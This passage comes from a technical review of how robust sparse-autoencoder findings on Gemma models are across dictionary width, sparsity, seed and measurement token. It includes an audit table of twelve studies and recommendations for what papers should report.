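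The result is strong evidence against taking such latents at face value, but the test is strict. Suppose a good latent fires on 90 percent of the texts it should fire on and the search tries 30 paraphrases. The latent would miss at least three of them 59 percent of the time by chance, and the actual search used Gemini to look for misses. Running the same search on latents for an easier concept, such as medicine, would show how many ordinary latents pass. If none do, we can learn little from the test about reasoning in particular. The false alarms are stronger evidence against the latents, because they are cases where the latent fired strongly on text with no reasoning in it.

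Ma and colleagues also offer a reason why a sparse dictionary might prefer a verbal cue to the reasoning itself. Suppose an activation consists of a cue of strength $a$ along one direction, such as the word "wait", plus reasoning content of strength $b$ that varies at random over $m$ other perpendicular directions. With an L1 penalty $\lambda$, the best sparse code keeps the cue at strength $a - \lambda/2$. The share of the squared reasoning content that it recovers is, on average, at most

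$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}$$

With $\lambda = 0.2$ and $b = 1$, this limit is 48 percent for 100 directions and 0.3 percent for 900. Spreading the content over more directions makes each component smaller, and the penalty removes small components first. Gemma Scope's penalty works slightly differently but also tends to remove small components. In this setting, it drops any component whose square is below $\lambda$. The argument assumes that the reasoning content has no recurring patterns. If there are such patterns, a wider dictionary could have latents for some of them, so it is worth repeating the search at 65k or 131k.

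The Gemma 2 result so far covers one layer and one width per model, and finding none in 40 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 percent. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning could be spread over many latents, or that one latent could respond to both a cue and the reasoning. They also chose their own candidates, so the result is evidence against the selection method but doesn't refute any particular published latent.

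### Text analysis

Dictionaries can describe texts as well as models. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, run documents through a language model and record each latent's highest activation in each document. To compare two collections, they look for latents active in many more documents from one than from the other. A language model turns the largest differences into hypotheses, and another checks them against the texts. One result was that the chat model Grok-4 clarifies ambiguous questions more often than nine other models, by 20 percentage points.

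After that check, the claim no longer depends on a latent. If the latent had a bad label or many gaps, the check would have corrected the figure or rejected the hypothesis. A poor dictionary can still cause the analyst to miss hypotheses. Jiang and colleagues warn that their methods are sensitive to which latents the SAE has learned. Retrieval and clustering use the activations directly to rank or group documents, so they should be more sensitive to this than comparisons of collections.

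The main results come from a dictionary with 65,536 latents for Llama 3.3 70B, so they don't recheck any findings about Gemma 2. For Gemma 2, it would be informative to count the checked differences that both a 16k and a 65k dictionary lead to.

### Do aggregate results survive more often?

Averages seem to hold up better than claims about single latents, but the evidence is very thin. Only three of these four cases concern Gemma 2, and only the faithfulness study, whose averages held up, changed the dictionary. None of the 80 candidate reasoning latents passed testing, the entity-recognition latents explained little of the model's behavior, and the first-letter latents in every dictionary examined failed to fire on some words with the right first letter. The refusal latents haven't yet been tested in a comparable way.

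This comparison isn't fair, however, because the findings were tested in different ways. The faithfulness averages were tested by changing the width or L0, the reasoning latents by deliberately searching for counterexamples, and the entity latents by using a stricter intervention. An average over thousands of questions might also do badly under the last two kinds of test.

We should also expect aggregates to survive a change of dictionary. The faithfulness measure removes the contributions of many latents at once, and controls in the same study show that these latents are nearly as influential as an equal number of the most strongly active ones. Their sum is therefore likely to be a large part of the reconstruction, and two dictionaries that reconstruct the same activation well must have similar totals, even if they divide the total among latents in completely different ways. So the survival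 of an aggregate is weak evidence that any particular latent in it would reappear.

The faithfulness study would be a good place to test the two levels together, because Wang and colleagues already have 16k and 131k dictionaries for the same layers of the 9B model and have run the same questions through both. They could look for a match for latent 10504 in the wider dictionary, remove each latent separately, and check whether the effects on individual answers agree across the two dictionaries as closely as they do when all the shared latents are removed.

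## How often does published work make these checks?

Nobody seems to have counted how often papers that use Gemma Scope repeat their findings with a second dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a survey of 138 studies up to October 2026. At least 64 of them used or compared existing dictionaries rather than mainly building new ones, so nearly half of the studies used a width, sparsity and seed that somebody else chose.

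The survey has no category for whether a study changed any of those choices, and Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that their counts don't show which experiments are missing. They also grade the evidence for different kinds of claim. For a claim about mechanism, the strongest grade calls for counterfactual inputs, controls for reconstruction error and tests of alternative pathways. None of the grades calls for a second dictionary, so a paper could be graded highly without using one.

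### An audit of five papers

Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, audited how papers report a different choice, the token at which they measure a latent's effect. When researchers remove a latent to measure its effect on the output, they usually do so at the token where it fires most strongly, and that token depends on the dictionary. For example, the medicine latent might be strongest at "surgeon" in the 16k dictionary, while its match at 65k is strongest at "dosage" in another text. Removing each could change the prediction by very different amounts just because the texts differ.

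The audit covered five papers that remove one latent at a time and report the size of the effect, including Cho and colleagues' study of single-token latents. Noël found no mention of the token in four of them. The fifth, by Templeton and colleagues, used one hand-picked token. (The audit's conclusion says that none of the five reports the token, which contradicts its own table.)

The choice of token matters a lot. Noël matched latents across six Gemma Scope dictionaries at layer 12 of the 2B model, spanning three widths and two sparsity levels. Matched latents had the same strongest token only 30 to 48 percent of the time, depending on the pair of dictionaries. Even latents with nearly identical directions shared it at most about 60 percent of the time.

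To measure how much this distorts a comparison, Noël trained six dictionaries from one seed, with small differences in training such as the learning rate or the order of the data. Let $v_a$ be the variance in effect size between latents, $v_{ab}$ the variance that arises because a latent's effect differs between dictionaries, and $v_e$ the rest. The expected squared correlation between effects measured in one set of $n$ dictionaries and in another is

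$$E\rho^2 = \frac{v_a}{v_a + v_{ab} + v_e/n}$$

When each dictionary used its own strongest tokens on Gemma 2 2B, $v_{ab}$ made up 7.6 percent of the variance and $E\rho^2$ was 0.74. When all six used the same tokens, $v_{ab}$ fell to about zero and $E\rho^2$ rose to 0.87. On Gemma 3 1B, $v_{ab}$'s share fell from 11.9 to 2.4 percent, or to 6.3 percent under another rule for choosing the common tokens. The dictionaries were trained on only 12 million tokens, and the comparison was limited to latents that fire at common tokens in all six. Still, anyone who compares a latent's effect at two widths should measure both on the same tokens, because using different tokens may produce a false disagreement.

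Other unreported choices can matter even more. The explained variance of one Gemma Scope dictionary fell from 0.863 to −3.5 when the first token of each text was included. The activation at that token is unusually large and poorly reconstructed.

Noël points out that a methods section can't reveal what researchers did but didn't report. Noël's own first draft used the strongest token without saying so, because it didn't seem like a choice. That draft also concluded that causal importance isn't a property of the latent, but Noël withdrew the claim after holding the token fixed.

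### Twelve studies of Gemma 2

The table below is an illustrative sample of twelve studies from 2024 to 2026. Each uses Gemma Scope latents to explain something Gemma 2 does, such as refusing, reasoning or spelling. The sample leaves out forum posts and studies that mainly score dictionaries or compare steering methods. Eleven of the studies were discussed in earlier sections. The twelfth, *When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026), looks for latents linked to harmful answers in eight languages. The studies came from searches on the stability of particular findings, not a systematic literature search, so they probably include more checks than a typical paper.

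A "1" under widths or L0 means the published analysis used a single value at each layer. "NR" means the study doesn't report the check, though someone may have made it. Blank cells are unassessed and don't enter the counts. "Other dictionaries" covers both independently trained SAEs and transcoders for Gemma 2.

| Study | Subject | Layers | Widths | L0 values | Other dictionaries | Non-SAE comparison | Other models |
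|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chanin and colleagues | First letters | all | 2 | several | NR | probe | two small models |
| Ferrando and colleagues | Familiar names | all | 1 | 1 | NR | NR | 9B, Llama |
| Tamoyan and colleagues | Known facts | many | 1 | 1 | NR | probe | 9B |
| Yeo and colleagues | Refusal | all | 1 | 1 | NR | probe, dense direction | |
| Che and Li | Familiar names | one per latent | 1 | 1 | NR | dense direction | Llama, Pythia |
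| Galeone and colleagues | Invented names | 22 | 1 | 1 | NR | probe, dense direction | three others |
| Joad and colleagues | Refusal | 9, 20, 31 | 1 | 1 | NR | dense direction | |
| Ma and colleagues | Reasoning | one per model | 1 | 1 | NR | | Gemma 3 |
| Wang and colleagues | Faithful reasoning | many | 2 | 2 | NR | | 9B |
| Zavattari and colleagues | Needless questions | 21 | 1 | 1 | NR | probe, dense direction | four families |
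| Cho and colleagues | Single words | all | 2 | several | Chanin's SAEs | | Gemma 3, GPT-2, Llama |
| Upadhyaya and Sikdar | Harmful answers | all | | | | | Llama, Qwen |

Eight of the twelve papers looked for their latents at several layers. Three of the eleven with an entry for width used two widths, but Cho and colleagues also changed the training recipe between them. Three of eleven used more than one L0, and only Cho and colleagues used independently trained dictionaries for Gemma 2. None of the papers reports two training runs that differ only in the seed, and none reports using a transcoder.

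Comparisons outside the dictionary were much more common. All ten studies with an entry for other models tested at least one, though two of them added only the other size of Gemma 2. On the extra models, studies sometimes tested a dense direction instead of latents, as Che and Li did on Llama. Seven of eight studies compared their latents with a probe or a dense direction.

We can't estimate a rate for the field from these counts. Two of the eleven studies changed only the width, and even if the eleven were a random sample, the true share of such studies could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 52 percent.

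### Why are second dictionaries rare?

People compare widths and L0s when the dictionaries are easy to get. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) tests width and L0 mainly on layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B, because Gemma Scope has the most dictionaries there. It leaves Llama out of these tests because Llama Scope has only one L0 and two widths per layer. Kantamneni and colleagues compared every width and L0 available at layer 20 of the 9B model before keeping three widths for their probing study. Researchers can't compare seeds this way because Gemma Scope has no repeated training runs.

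Neuronpedia's defaults and labels probably add to the pattern. A researcher who switches to a dictionary without labels has to either pay to have a language model write them or read many sample texts herself.

The compute required is a good reason not to retrain a dictionary. Lieberum and colleagues call SAEs potentially "highly expensive and difficult to train", and this was one reason they released Gemma Scope. Noël trained six small dictionaries in about four hours on one consumer GPU, but each saw only 12 million tokens. At that speed, training a 16k Gemma Scope dictionary on its 4 billion tokens would take about nine days. A short run is a poor substitute, since Ghosh and colleagues found that most BatchTopK latents were still far from settled at 25 million tokens.

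The extra computation is a much weaker reason not to try another width or L0. A 65k dictionary for the 2B model has about 300 million weights, so the file is only about 1.2 gigabytes at 32 bits per weight. The researcher can save the model's activations once and pass them through both dictionaries. Regenerating thousands of steered answers and having another model grade them takes more computation, but she could still repeat the selection step and one intervention on a subset.

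I suspect that some checks are hard to find more because their results are ambiguous than because of page limits, since appendices usually have room. If a latent is missing at 65k, the cause may be splitting, absorption or a mistake in the original finding. Telling these apart takes several more tests, which is unattractive to researchers trying to finish a paper.

### Is a second width the right thing to ask for?

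These studies may have chosen better checks. If the "medicine" latent really detects long texts, a 65k dictionary probably has a latent for long texts too, so the flawed finding would pass a width check. A causal test can be far more informative. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 80 percent of flawed findings and 90 percent of sound ones pass a width check, passing raises the odds that a finding is sound by a factor of only 1.1. If 5 percent of flawed findings and 70 percent of sound ones pass a good causal test, passing raises the odds by a factor of 14.

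Zavattari and colleagues, for example, found that steering strongly along a probe direction stopped most of Gemma 2's needless questions. They chose the layer and steering strength on training episodes, then tested each model once on new ones. Across five model families, including Gemma 2, steering stopped between 72 and 100 percent of the questions. Random directions tested the same way stopped at most one of 74. Only five of the thirteen candidate families qualified, because a model had to both ask needless questions and sometimes act directly. For those five families, this is strong evidence about behavior, and checking a second SAE width would add almost nothing to it.

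The objection is weaker for claims about a latent. A causal test with one dictionary can show that removing latent 4,021 changes the output, but not that another dictionary would contain such a latent. Testing a second model doesn't show this either, because that model has its own dictionary. If the results match, the finding is probably fairly general, but a mismatch could come from either the model or the dictionary.

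Upadhyaya and Sikdar's comparison of Gemma 2 9B, Llama and Qwen has this problem. In Gemma, latents associated with harmless answers peaked at an earlier layer than those associated with harmful answers in five of eight languages. The order was reversed in five languages for Llama and six for Qwen. They interpret this as a difference in how the models represent safety, but it could also come from the dictionaries, because they used Gemma Scope's JumpReLU dictionaries for Gemma and trained their own BatchTopK dictionaries for Llama and Qwen. At most layers, the Gemma dictionaries must also have been trained on the base model, because none are available for the chat model at those layers. If the order were random, at least five of eight languages would show a given order 36 percent of the time.

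### A fuller check on Gemma 3

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, gives an example of a more thorough check. Karne tested whether the same latents fire on the same content in different languages and scripts. Serbian is useful for this because it is written in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and software can convert one script to the other without changing a word. For 300 sentences, Karne recorded the latents active at the last token in every layer of Gemma 3 27B, using 16k dictionaries from Gemma Scope 2. Overlap is again the number of latents active in both texts divided by the number active in either.

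An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase had an average overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. The two scripts of the same Serbian sentence had an overlap of 0.73. An appendix repeats the analysis with one choice changed at a time:

| Choice | Main analysis | Recheck | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | 16k | 262k | Less overlap, same pattern |
| L0 | 10 to 20 | higher | Same pattern |
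| Tokens used | last token | mean or maximum over tokens | Mixed |
| Model size | 27B | 1B, 12B | Same pattern, noisier at 1B |
| Model and dictionary | Gemma 3, Gemma Scope 2 | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama Scope | Less overlap, similar pattern |

Only the last token's activations cleanly separated related texts from unrelated ones. Averaging over tokens preserved the order of the comparisons but gave results that varied erratically between layers, and taking the maximum pushed nearly all overlaps towards 1. The result is robust to the choice of dictionary but depends on how one reads the activations.

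The study's main warning is about labels, which it checks less thoroughly than the overlap result. Karne took latents whose labels describe content and that fire on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, then tested them on other versions of the sentences. At layer 53, they failed to fire on 7.3 percent of English paraphrases and 30.1 percent of Serbian translations. They failed on Cyrillic text 1.35 times as often as on the same text in Latin letters. The test covers only the four layers for which Neuronpedia has labels. Karne repeated it with labels from a second language model and on two smaller Gemma 3 models, but varied width and L0 only for the overlap result.

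Those changes could well affect the label test, because latents in Gemma 2 tend to miss more cases in wider and sparser dictionaries. An L0 of 10 to 20 is very low, so a higher one might reduce the misses, though not necessarily the gap between languages. Some misses come from incomplete labels. When Karne inspected 60 misses by hand, the labeled concept was present in only 58 percent of the sentences. The appendix has no second training run, so even this example is not a full check.

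### What should a paper report?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a November review of interpretability for AI safety, makes six recommendations for studies that use SAEs. It recommends reporting the shares of dead and duplicate latents and the stability across seeds, using interventions to test whether a latent is necessary, sufficient and specific, and comparing SAEs with other methods for safety-critical uses. It also recommends trying several SAE types, describing the latents as one valid decomposition among several, and considering a supervised method such as a probe when the concept is known in advance.

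These recommendations are sensible, but none of the six covers width, L0 or layer, which are the choices a Gemma Scope user can vary most easily. The one about seeds is the hardest to follow because it requires new training runs. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that combining results across seeds takes more compute. For a study that uses only a few latents, an independently trained public dictionary at the same layer is a less exact substitute that requires less compute.

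Noël's recommendations are more specific. A paper that reports the effect of removing a latent should state which tokens it measured the effect on and how many it used per latent. It should divide the effect by the size of the change to the activation, since removing a strongly active latent changes the activation more. In one comparison of a trained dictionary's rarest latents with a random dictionary, the trained latents had about 0.7 times the effect of the random ones before this correction and 1.7 times after it. The paper should also exclude special tokens and give the range of results across reasonable training choices.

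A paper on the medicine latent could give most of the basic information in one sentence: Gemma 2 2B base, residual stream after layer 12, Gemma Scope 16k, L0 82, the latent's number, and the tokens used for measurement. A second sentence could list the other widths, L0 values and dictionaries the researcher tried, including those where the finding failed, or say that she tried none. Readers could then tell whether a missing check was never made or just never reported.
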